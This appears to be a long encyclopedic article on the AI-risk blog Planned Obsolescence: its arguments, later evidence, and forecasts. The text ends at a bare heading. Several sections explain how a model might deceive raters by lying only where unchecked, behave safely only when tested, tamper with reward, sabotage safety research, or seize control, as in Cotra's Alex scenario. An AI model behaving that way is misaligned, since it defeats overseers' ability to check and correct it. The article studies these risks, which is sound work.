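# Planned Obsolescence, the AI-risk blog founded by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper

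## March 2023: the blog's aims and its first arguments about deceptive AI

Planned Obsolescence is a blog about the future of artificial intelligence and how hard it may be to get AI systems to do what people intend. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper started it in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made a capable language model available to the general public. Posts have appeared irregularly since then, and in January 2026 the blog moved to the newsletter platform Substack, with Cotra as its editor.

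When the blog began, Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. In early 2023 she said she had recently taken on much of its grantmaking for technical AI safety research. Piper was a journalist at Vox, an American news site, where she wrote about AI risk for readers with no background in it.

Cotra and Piper had both thought a good deal about the biggest technical and political obstacles to AI going well. But according to Cotra's launch notice, *New blog: Planned Obsolescence* (2023), much of that thinking was either unwritten or in long technical reports. The blog was meant to make it accessible to a broader audience than that of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many regulars already knew the arguments. Cotra posted the notice on both sites, and a forum reader asked for every blog post to be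 shared there too. The reply was that she and Piper were aiming for "a pretty high post volume", too high to copy everything across.

In the opening post, *What we're doing here*, Cotra says the blog's purpose is to think ahead to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. The blog's title refers to human judgment becoming outdated in that future. It comes from the business term for designing a product so that its buyers will soon need a new one.

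The posts were short, and each came with a recording in a synthetic copy of its author's voice, which the founders made with the voice-cloning tool Descript Overdub. The podcast feed carries an apology for any stiltedness. The recording of *Playing the training game*, which contains the central argument of the seven launch posts, lasts just under eight minutes.

### Obedience and goodness

The launch posts assume that chatbots are built by a method that was still new to most readers. A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, slightly adjusting the network's internal numbers after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to help anyone. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgments and uses its score, called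 the reward, to adjust the first model, so that whatever produced a high-scoring answer becomes a little more likely to happen again. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nobody writes a rule of honesty into the system, so training encourages honesty only to the extent that honest answers earn better ratings.

Cotra uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. In *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, she stresses how little this guarantees. With perfect alignment techniques, she wrote, Google could train very smart models that would be fully motivated to increase its ad revenue, sell its customers' private information, censor YouTube videos criticizing Xi Jinping, or do "whatever else Google asks them to do (good or bad!)". Completely solving the problem of AIs that pursue their own aims would therefore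 not reduce the danger of an obedient AI with a bad owner.

A reader on LessWrong objected that the line is blurrier than this. If Google tells a very powerful AI to raise ad revenue, the AI might cover the earth with computers that run ad servers and bots that click on the ads. If Google adds that nobody may die and that its executives must stay in charge and be happy with the outcome, the AI might tamper with the executives' minds. Nearly any large plan also slightly changes how many people die, so the AI needs some view of how many deaths count as an ordinary side effect. The reader argued that once developers have an AI that handles all of this as the executives would wish, they are most of the way to building a good AI.

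The reply in the thread was that Google never wanted the bots, so an AI that built them would be misaligned by definition. An aligned AI acts on its best guess at what people meant, which may be wrong, but it does not try to disempower them. Models in 2023 already seemed able to infer that someone who asks for coffee does not want stolen coffee.

That makes the definition workable, but it doesn't settle how much moral understanding an AI would need before it could safely act on its best guesses while holding great power. The participants continued to disagree about this. One of them thought that an AI that cared about common-sense morality for its own sake would already be close to one that people could "let run wild". Cotra's next two posts concern a case outside this dispute, in which the AI understands perfectly well what people want and does something else.

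### What a model might know about its position

*Situational awareness*, the third post, is about a model's knowledge of its own circumstances: that it is a machine-learning model, which company is training it, roughly what data it learned from, what its trainers hope to see and what would displease them. (Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name is about something else, namely how few people, in his view, had grasped how near very powerful AI was.)

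Cotra argues that ordinary training pushes models towards this knowledge, because a system that precisely understands how people will evaluate it earns more reward than one that doesn't. Suppose a company pays contractors to rate summaries of long legal agreements and gives them ten minutes per summary. A model that has learned this, explicitly or not, can focus on the clauses that a hurried reader will check. It will outscore an equally skilled model that spreads its effort evenly. The adjustment after each rating is enough to produce this result, even if nobody at the company wants it.

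It was unclear how much situational awareness models had in early 2023. Cotra discussed Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a talk that February, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*. She guessed that Sydney received a standard prompt at the start of each conversation, and she thought it less impressive for a model to know its situation when someone had just told it in plain English. She found it more telling when a model inferred something from what she called the "ancestral memory" of its training data, and she said other researchers were getting some results of that subtler kind.

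The talk's title refers to a practical problem, which is that a safety test is informative only if a safe model and an unsafe one would behave differently on it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is safe after it passes equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the chance that a safe model passes to the chance that an unsafe one does. If an unsafe model can recognize the test and has a reason to behave, both chances are close to one, so the ratio is too, and the developer learns almost nothing. An audience member suggested preventing the model from telling whether it is in training, and compared this to a placebo. This would make the test informative again, but only as long as a capable model could find no clue that gave the difference away.

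Tests of what a model *can* do avoid part of the problem of deception, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it might hide one it has. *The ethics of AI red-teaming*, another launch post, defends such tests, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a system. It argues that if society accepts the release of millions of spam bots, it should at least study what they can do.

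### The training game

Cotra uses "playing the training game" to mean doing whatever earns high ratings in training, whether or not the developers want it. The argument is that raters reward what looks good to them, which is usually what is good. But raters sometimes lack time or expertise, and then a dishonest answer can look better than an honest one. A model that understands its raters can tell when this happens.

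Around the time of the launch, Cotra gave an interview to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, titled *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*. It includes a toy case in which an AI tricks its raters about how much money it has earned. In a version with invented numbers, an AI runs an online shop and reports its takings to raters, who score each report from 1 to 10. Only half of the sales pass through a bank account that the raters can inspect. An honest report gets a 6, while an inflated one gets a 9 if the raters believe it and a 1 if they catch it.

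| What the AI does | Sales that raters can check | Sales that they cannot check | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly every time | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Inflates every report | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Inflates only what nobody can check | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

Honesty earns better ratings than indiscriminate lying, so at first the ratings push the AI toward honesty. Once it can tell the two kinds of sale apart, selective lying earns better ratings than either. Each time the raters catch and penalize a lie, the AI learns something about where they look. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, a lie earns a higher rating on average than honesty whenever 9(1 − *p*) + *p* is greater than 6, or *p* is below three eighths. Situational awareness lets the AI estimate *p*.

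Better auditing is only a partial fix. Even if the raters could check nine tenths of the sales, the selective liar would still average 6.3. It would lose its advantage only if the raters could check every sale, or if the AI could no longer tell which ones they could check.

In the interview, Cotra uses the analogy of an orphaned eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants by a work trial or an interview, but has no résumés or references to check. An applicant who plans to rob the child has a strong incentive to interview well.

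Cotra had made this case at far greater length in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She thought that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in science and technology, could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years. She asked what would follow if a company built it mostly with existing methods, by training one large network on a wide variety of difficult tasks with human feedback. In her scenario, a company called Magma is racing its competitors, so it gives its model, Alex, whatever abilities would increase Alex's impact on the world. Alex comes to understand how its designers built it, how training works and how the designers think. Cotra argues that while people remain in control, Alex can best maximize reward by appearing safe and aligned at all times. She concludes that as copies of Alex do more and more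 of the world's work, people lose control of events, and at some point seizing control becomes a better strategy for Alex than pleasing them.

An eight-minute post can explain the mechanism but has little room for the conditions. The long essay argues that takeover is likely if companies race ahead, this way of training scales to transformative AI, and nobody adds safety measures beyond the obvious ones. A newcomer who reads only about the training game could easily mistake it for a description of chatbots already in use. The essay's companion, *Appendices without specific countermeasures*, explains why the models of the time could not yet test the argument. It also works through awkward cases, such as whether Alex would tamper with its own reward if it had the chance. A model that considered the future might not, because Magma might find out later, issue a large negative reward and retrain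 it more heavily.

The academic paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, also criticizes writings like the long version for being very informal and engaging little with the research literature. It nonetheless reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that advanced systems could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward if companies train them like today's most capable models.

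### Does training on reward produce a system that seeks reward?

The shop example shows that selective lying scores best, but not that training would produce it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, had disputed this step in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In Turner's account, reward is an event that strengthens whatever computations came just before it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins when the button is pressed, so the habits related to those grow stronger. The robot may never form any representation of the button, let alone a wish to have it pressed. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that a trained system wants reward just because reward shaped it.

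Some later evidence fits Turner's picture well. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and this reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so the ChatGPT models learned to mention them. They could have learned this without knowing or caring about their reward.

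Defenders of the training-game argument can concede much of this. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* grants that reinforcement learning does not generally find the best possible strategy, especially in an environment as complicated as the real world, and that any given training run may miss an effective trick. But if a model finds such a trick even occasionally, the trick will earn reward and become more frequent. More capable and better-informed models should find these tricks more often.

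Cotra's argument also depends less on a desire for reward than its critics sometimes suppose. In her appendices, she allows that Alex might care about short-term reward or about something longer-term, and she expects it to play the training game in either case. A model with an unrelated long-term aim has a reason to score well, since a low score could lead its trainers to change it. But this answer also requires the model to have acquired a lasting aim of its own before training on the ratings removed it. Turner's objection therefore makes the bad outcome less certain but does not show that it is unlikely. Experiments would be needed to show how often real training produces reward-seeking, and hardly any existed in March 2023.

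### Getting help from systems that nobody trusts

*Training AIs to help us align AIs* argues that models could give real help with alignment even if they are playing the training game, though asking for their help may then seem reckless. A model that pursues high ratings will do good alignment research if that research earns high ratings. This applies to work that raters can check, where the honest report is also the one that scores best.

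Everything then depends on whether people can recognize good alignment work. *Training AI to do alignment research* questions whether they can. Judging research is easier than producing it, but perhaps not by much. In 2021, informed people could not tell which of two prominent theorists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, was right about how abruptly AI would transform the world. Graders who can't tell good research from bad will tend to reward a model for repeating their own mistakes. The difficulty probably varies by task, since people can check for a bug in code by running it but can't test a theory of how future minds will behave that way. As a solution, the essay proposes training AI agents to improve their beliefs.

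Cotra described the plan as a stressful race in which alignment techniques would have to improve before the models became able to seize the data center they run on. People would have to double-check everything the models produced, and might end up changing the preferences of unwilling AIs without being able to tell whether those AIs had moral standing. "I desperately wish we could collectively slow down," she wrote, though she said she did not expect to get her way entirely.

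Three years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all made the plan part of their stated approach to safety. Cotra pointed this out in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan…* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview from October 2025 published the following February. By then she had joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She still did not dismiss the idea, and compared AI to cars, which gave criminals new opportunities but were also available to the police. But she thought AI would be a much harder case, with perhaps 12 months between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence.

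She also saw more ways to fail than before. In 2023 the main worry was whether people could judge the work. In the interview she added that competition might keep companies from ever shifting their AI labor from building stronger models to making them safe, and that none had committed to a figure for how much they would shift. AIs might turn out to be good at AI research and poor at everything else, including safety research. Models hostile to people would also have a motive to sabotage the projects meant to restrain them. In 80,000 Hours' transcript, she said that people must either check everything the AIs do, which slows the work down, or stop checking and give the AIs the power to take control. She hoped to move through the transition in stages, more slowly than companies would by default, with protective work at each stage.

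*Alignment researchers disagree a lot* warns people in the field that they may be working from radically different assumptions than their colleagues without noticing. The disputes over these launch posts support this, since people who agreed that AI might be very dangerous disagreed about whether training produces reward-seekers and whether an AI can be obedient without being good. By the time of the later interview, Cotra had noticed that people's views about AI risk go together with their views about speed. Many people expect the years to 2050 to bring about as much change as the last 25 did, so they find it hard to take a frantic 12-month window seriously. Cotra thinks there is a pretty good chance of something more like 10,000 years of progress in the same period.

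## April 2023 to December 2025: the pace of progress, a pause, safety tests and other explainers

Cotra's expectation of a frantic 12-month window goes back to an argument she made on the blog a few weeks after its launch. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would soon build something better still. Cotra (2023), in *AIs accelerating AI research*, thought popular accounts of the explosion were too all-or-nothing, because they usually have it begin only once that superhuman machine exists.

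### A loop that starts early

GPT-4 could not do AI research by itself, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. Cotra knew of one researcher who put off all coding when ChatGPT went down for six hours. If this help lets people build the next model sooner, that model can do more of their work and help them build the one after it sooner still.

A made-up example shows why the later rounds matter most. Suppose each new generation of models takes 12 months of work, and AI does its share in almost no time. Handing a tenth of the work to AI saves a little more than a month. Handing over half cuts the total to six months, and nine tenths cuts it to about five weeks. But if three of the 12 months are spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, extra labor can't cut the total below three months.

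Cotra left open how much of the acceleration would come before AI could do all of the research. She referred readers to a long report by her colleague Tom Davidson on takeoff speed, which she described as how quickly and suddenly the world would move from its present state to one in which AI has made people obsolete. A follow-up post, "Continuous doesn't mean slow", argued that a lab whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year, according to the summary in the Planned Obsolescence podcast feed.

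Davidson seems to have written that post and also *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* (2023), which refers back to an earlier post that another contributor credits to "Tom". The growth post responds to economists such as Bryan Caplan, who doubted that any one technology would raise growth by even a percentage point a year. Davidson shares their doubt about GPT-4 and notes that computers and the internet did not speed up growth either. But growth has sped up over the very long run, from below 0.1% a year in the distant past to about 1% around 1800 and about 3% in recent decades. His explanation, which he calls the consensus view in economics, is that people now put far more effort into innovation. About 20 million people work in research and development. He guesses that 2,000 years ago the effort was a thousand times smaller, because the population was about 30 times smaller and the share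 of people doing research was perhaps 30 times smaller too.

AI could raise that effort again because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Davidson estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could then run it on 300,000 tasks at once. A larger model also needs more training data, so the computing power needed for training grows roughly with the square of the model's size, while the computing power needed to run it grows only in proportion to its size. A hypothetical GPT-8 with 10,000 times as many parameters would need 100 million times the computing power to train, and those chips could then run 10,000 times as many tasks at once, or 3 billion. Since AIs don't sleep, that would equal 9 billion people working eight-hour days. If 2 billion of them did research, the world's research workforce would be 100 times its present size.

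Growth would not necessarily rise 100-fold, since on Davidson's own figures a thousandfold increase in effort accompanied a roughly thirtyfold increase in growth. He also grants that ideas get harder to find and that some innovation requires physical work, though he thinks AI might design robots to do it. The post gives a good reason to think AI could differ from earlier technologies, but much less guidance on how large the difference would be.

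### How far off the forecasts were

All of this implied much faster progress than most experts expected. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra, 2023), an August post that Piper co-drafted, gave a reason not to rely too heavily on the experts. In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, estimated how AI would score on two tests in June 2022. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH, which has problems from high school competitions.

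| Test | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | 11 points |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% | 37 points |

The forecasters expected a gain of six points on MATH, but the actual gain was 43. They had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did.

The error on MATH is a little less serious than it looks. The 50% score came from a single paper, on a model called Minerva, which appeared one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so two days before the deadline the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, also went through the problems and judged many of them, perhaps most, to be routine. Cotra's case does not depend on this one result. AI experts surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022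 expected that AI would need years to be able to write an essay for a high school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months.

Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were much better, but Cotra expected another surprise. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. She thought a training run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

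Money was only part of her explanation for the speed. In *Scale, schlep, and systems* (October 2023), Cotra and Piper distinguished scale from schlep. Scale means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and using that power more efficiently. Schlep is the tedious work of making a model usable, such as writing better prompts, adding web search, collecting examples of a particular task and designing a decent interface. For example, ChatGPT used basically the same technology as InstructGPT, which had been available for some time to anyone willing to open an account and deal with a page of technical settings. InstructGPT was used mostly by researchers, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

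Cotra and Piper considered scale by far the bigger factor up to that point, but they expected major economic change over the next decade even if nobody ever trained a model larger than GPT-4. One of their examples was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. It works only on fairly large models and helps the largest most. They compared it to a scratchpad, which helps a genius mathematician more than a six-year-old. They also imagined a model that could spend days on one question, writing notes to itself.

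This part of the post has held up well. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Import AI (2026) reports that it rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, and to about six hours in 2025. Scale and schlep have also become harder to separate, since teaching a model to use its scratchpad well takes a great deal of computing power too.

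### What a delay would cost

In late March 2023 an open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Piper (2023) wanted AI development to slow down immediately and then further, but she was unsure whether the letter would help.

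Piper's doubts about the pause were mostly practical. She thought OpenAI might be the only company able to train a model larger than GPT-4 within six months. If so, the pause would restrict only OpenAI while its rivals caught up, and OpenAI might then feel pressure to do an even bigger training run than it had planned. If the labs resumed work afterwards, the public might conclude that the pause had been for show. She preferred that labs make a lasting commitment to have outsiders audit each new generation of models. She thought the most important time to pause would be later, when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete.

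A forum reader cited a thread by Barnett, which argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a ban on large training runs. Ending the ban could then cause a sudden jump in ability, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. Another commenter thought the pause mattered less than the letter's effect on public discussion, since ordinary people could now talk about the subject without ridicule.

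*The costs of caution* (2023), apparently also by Piper, considers an objection from someone on Twitter that people with terminal illnesses can't wait for a moratorium. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. AI that could do the work of scientists might replace tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of better ones. Piper argued that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such AI. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and hastening advanced AI might be their best hope of living much longer. She still wanted to slow AI development because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high.

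Piper did not put numbers on this tradeoff, but rough arithmetic shows why she could hold both views. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would allow at most about 55 million preventable deaths, and that many only if the AI would have ended death altogether. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. Commenters gave reasons to think a delay would cause fewer deaths than this, since medicine is limited by clinical trials and manufacturing as well as a shortage of researchers, and many poor people still die of diseases that doctors already know how to cure. So the argument depends mainly on whether a given delay would reduce the risk of extinction that much, and Piper's worries about the open letter show how easily a delay could fail to reduce it at all.

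### Tests for dangerous biology

Pausing at the brink also requires some way to recognize it. The blog returned to this problem in August 2024 with the first of two guest posts by Luca Righetti. Righetti then worked at Open Philanthropy, which had funded some of the tests he discussed. The *Planned Obsolescence* page on Ghost, the platform that hosted the old site, lists no posts between October 2023 and Righetti's first.

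In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) imagines the head of an AI company who needs to know whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The model does well on hard biology questions, but making an experiment work takes more than knowing facts. Even if the model can also troubleshoot laboratory procedures, a beginner may not know what to ask it, or may lack the manual skill to follow its advice. A model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Companies then write a somewhat harder test and face the same ambiguity a year later.

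Righetti proposed working backward from a result that would convince nearly everyone. In his hypothetical "gold standard", non-experts would spend about three months trying to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would have $50,000 and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage. Half would have AI mentors, and the other half would have only the internet. He admitted that people would still argue about the threshold, and wondered whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough.

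His second post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (Righetti, 2024), examined the evidence OpenAI had published on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk from o1-preview, an early version of o1. OpenAI rated the risk "medium", meaning that the model could help experts but not novices. A "high" rating would have required OpenAI, under its own voluntary policy, to add safeguards before release. OpenAI had not finished a hands-on laboratory study, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. For each test, Righetti asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice and whether the model had clearly failed it.

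| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory procedures | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge: details that papers leave out | 69.1% (near-final version) | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios: planning work with DNA | 39.4% (near-final version) | 60%, with specialized software |

The model had matched the experts on ProtocolQA, though OpenAI did not state this in its report. On the tacit knowledge test, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had, because there was no human score to compare with the model's 69%. The model clearly trailed the experts only on Cloning Scenarios, and Righetti doubted that this gap mattered much, because the test's designers had built it to measure help for professional biologists. The model also had to answer in one go and without software. A novice working with it might do better,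 as novices had with GPT-4o on an earlier set of questions. However, the US AI Safety Institute had given o1-preview some software tools and found no clear effect on the cloning test.

Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he suspected that OpenAI could not either. He did not claim that the model was dangerous, and his criticism did not show that it was. He also praised the company for publishing enough to make the criticism possible. The comments under the LessWrong copy contain no identifiable reply from OpenAI. In one comment, the creator of a similar test, BioLP-bench, pointed out that two models with nearly equal scores on ProtocolQA could differ by more than a factor of two on BioLP-bench.

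OpenAI's position changed over the next year. In June 2025, its executives expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high level, Fortune (2025) reported. In the report on *ChatGPT agent*, the company acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices but chose to take precautions anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. Righetti had made a similar argument about o1-preview, though there is no sign that his post caused the change.

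Righetti went on to work on how companies report such tests. He was the corresponding author of *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard that calls for companies to describe their questions, their methods and the human scores for comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then applied it to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, including full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities and a statement of what result would prove the conclusion wrong. The omissions can mislead readers. OpenAI had used an easy format of one virology test, which hid o3's improvement over o1. Both models scored 59%, but in the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

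That comparison covers only spring 2025, and it is unclear how much reporting has improved since. Companies were still publishing strong scores on knowledge tests in 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, warn that such scores may overstate a model's practical help. Their study, with Righetti as a senior author, is the closest yet to his gold standard. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that model the production of a virus, half with AI and half with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group's result was close to the 5% in Righetti's hypothetical, and it might have looked alarming without the comparison group.

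The trial could easily have missed a real benefit to novices, because the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% but few participants succeeded. Participants with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate puts the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, which Righetti's novices would have had to find for themselves. The gain is much clearer on computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies.

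### Other ways to explain the risk

The blog most similar to Planned Obsolescence is Cold Takes, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, began in 2021. Like Cotra and Piper, Karnofsky wrote for people without a technical background and drew on long reports by colleagues, including one by Cotra. But his best-known series builds a single argument over many posts, while Cotra and Piper wrote shorter pieces that a newcomer could read in any order. Both blogs let a patient reader check much of what they read. For instance, Davidson's estimate for GPT-8 is in a footnote with its assumptions, so anyone who doubts one of them can redo the calculation.

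Piper's journalism at Vox served people who came for the news. It could reach far more readers, but they had to rely more on her judgment and on the experts she quoted. In 2025 she moved to The Argument, an online magazine, which at first put her review of a book on AI risk co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky behind a paywall. A longtime Yudkowsky reader commented there that Piper's framing was the one to share with friends who found him off-putting, and complained that the paywall got in the way. The magazine later made the review free.

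The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. It defends the claim in its title for a general audience and explains much of its argument through parables and a fictional AI takeover. This makes the argument easy to follow but hard to test. Another commenter on Piper's review rejected the comparison between humans and less intelligent creatures, saying its examples were too specific to generalize.

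*AI 2027*, from April 2025, is also a story, but one with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors imagine a company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over first its programming and then its research, as in Cotra's feedback loop. In one ending the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control. Supplements set out the forecasts behind the story, and readers can compare its early chapters with real events. A vivid sequence of events can feel more likely than it is. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, all ten happen only about 11% of the time. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls it a well-thought-out exercise that depends on a few key assumptions, above all that coding agents will mature into research agents and speed up progress as much as 100-fold, even counting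 the time that experiments take.

Planned Obsolescence published nothing in 2025. Almost all the evidence of who read it comes from people already interested in AI risk. *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April* lists its launch among the Effective Altruism Forum's leading posts of those weeks. On the forum, Piper's post on the pause had a vote score of 103, Cotra's post on AI research 84, and Righetti's first post only 23. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2024 piece by Righetti on missing human comparisons, apparently the November post, so specialists in AI testing read at least some of the blog's work. There is no comparable evidence that the blog reached the general readers for whom Cotra and Piper had started it.

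## January to August 2026: clearer milestones and scored forecasts

Planned Obsolescence resumed on 5 January 2026 as an occasional newsletter on Substack. The announcement listed Cotra as editor and did not mention Piper, and Cotra wrote all the posts discussed below. The 2023 posts had mostly argued that AI progress could be very fast. Cotra now tried to define what she expected and to put dates and probabilities on it.

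### A replacement for "AGI"

In the first post on the new Planned Obsolescence site, Cotra argued against relying on the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically qualified as AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the question was worth arguing about, because people interpret words like "most" so differently that they can agree on a date for AGI while expecting very different futures.

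She proposed forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead, meaning a collection of AI systems, chips, power plants, factories and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

These systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on to stay switched on. They could multiply at first by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centers and power stations to run them. They would also have to find new materials as old ones became scarce and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thought all this would require new science.

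The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, because an AI that knows how to maintain a power grid still needs robots to do it. Cotra considered this an advantage because it brings out real disagreements about the future. She expected companies to automate the AI industry within about two years of having the necessary technology, which others might doubt. The milestone is also directly linked to extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also shut themselves down. AIs might still take control earlier, while they depended on people for physical work, so Cotra warned against waiting for self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures.

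She thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

### The case for a much later date

Cotra debated those odds with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Lee gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it would never happen at 10% or 20%.

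Lee's doubts came from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. He wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere, since they worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they still haven't. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. They lack anything like the human hand's sense of touch, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Lee expected companies to prefer simpler machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest. Those people would have to be on site all over the world, for example at a mine in Chile.

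He also pointed to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that the robots mainly lack good AI to control them. She said chip companies would profit from training AI on their workers' unwritten knowledge, and a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. She also thought superintelligent systems might skip conventional robots and design small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves.

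The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year. If none wears out, there will be about 10 million after ten years, which might be enough for Cotra, who spoke of needing millions of bodies. Lee spoke of 100 million to a billion, and the total would first pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. But if each robot lasts only a week, about 100,000 will be working at the end of the ten years.

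Both said that rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots would support Cotra's view. In her ten-year estimate, Cotra also assumes large gains in AI's general intelligence, which could speed up robotics. Her February post was about how large this effect would be.

### Years of progress per year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggested that many people who worry little about extinction now expect AGI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. Takeoff speed is usually defined as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but both terms are vague. Cotra proposed instead to estimate how fast technology would advance if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The estimate would be the number of years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years,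 made in each calendar year.

On the "fast" view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting superintelligence then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop also has to include robots, chip factories and power plants, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspected that most skeptics expect no takeoff at all and think AI will either speed up research modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

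If technology advances by 1.5 years of ordinary progress each year, a country with a six-month lead in AI is nine months of ordinary progress ahead. If it advances by 100 years each year, the same lead puts the country half a century ahead, which could decide a war.

This was Cotra's suspicion about what skeptics believe, and she offered no survey evidence for it. It can't explain the whole disagreement, since people who expect a fast takeoff may still disagree about whether training produces AIs that work against their developers.

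### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

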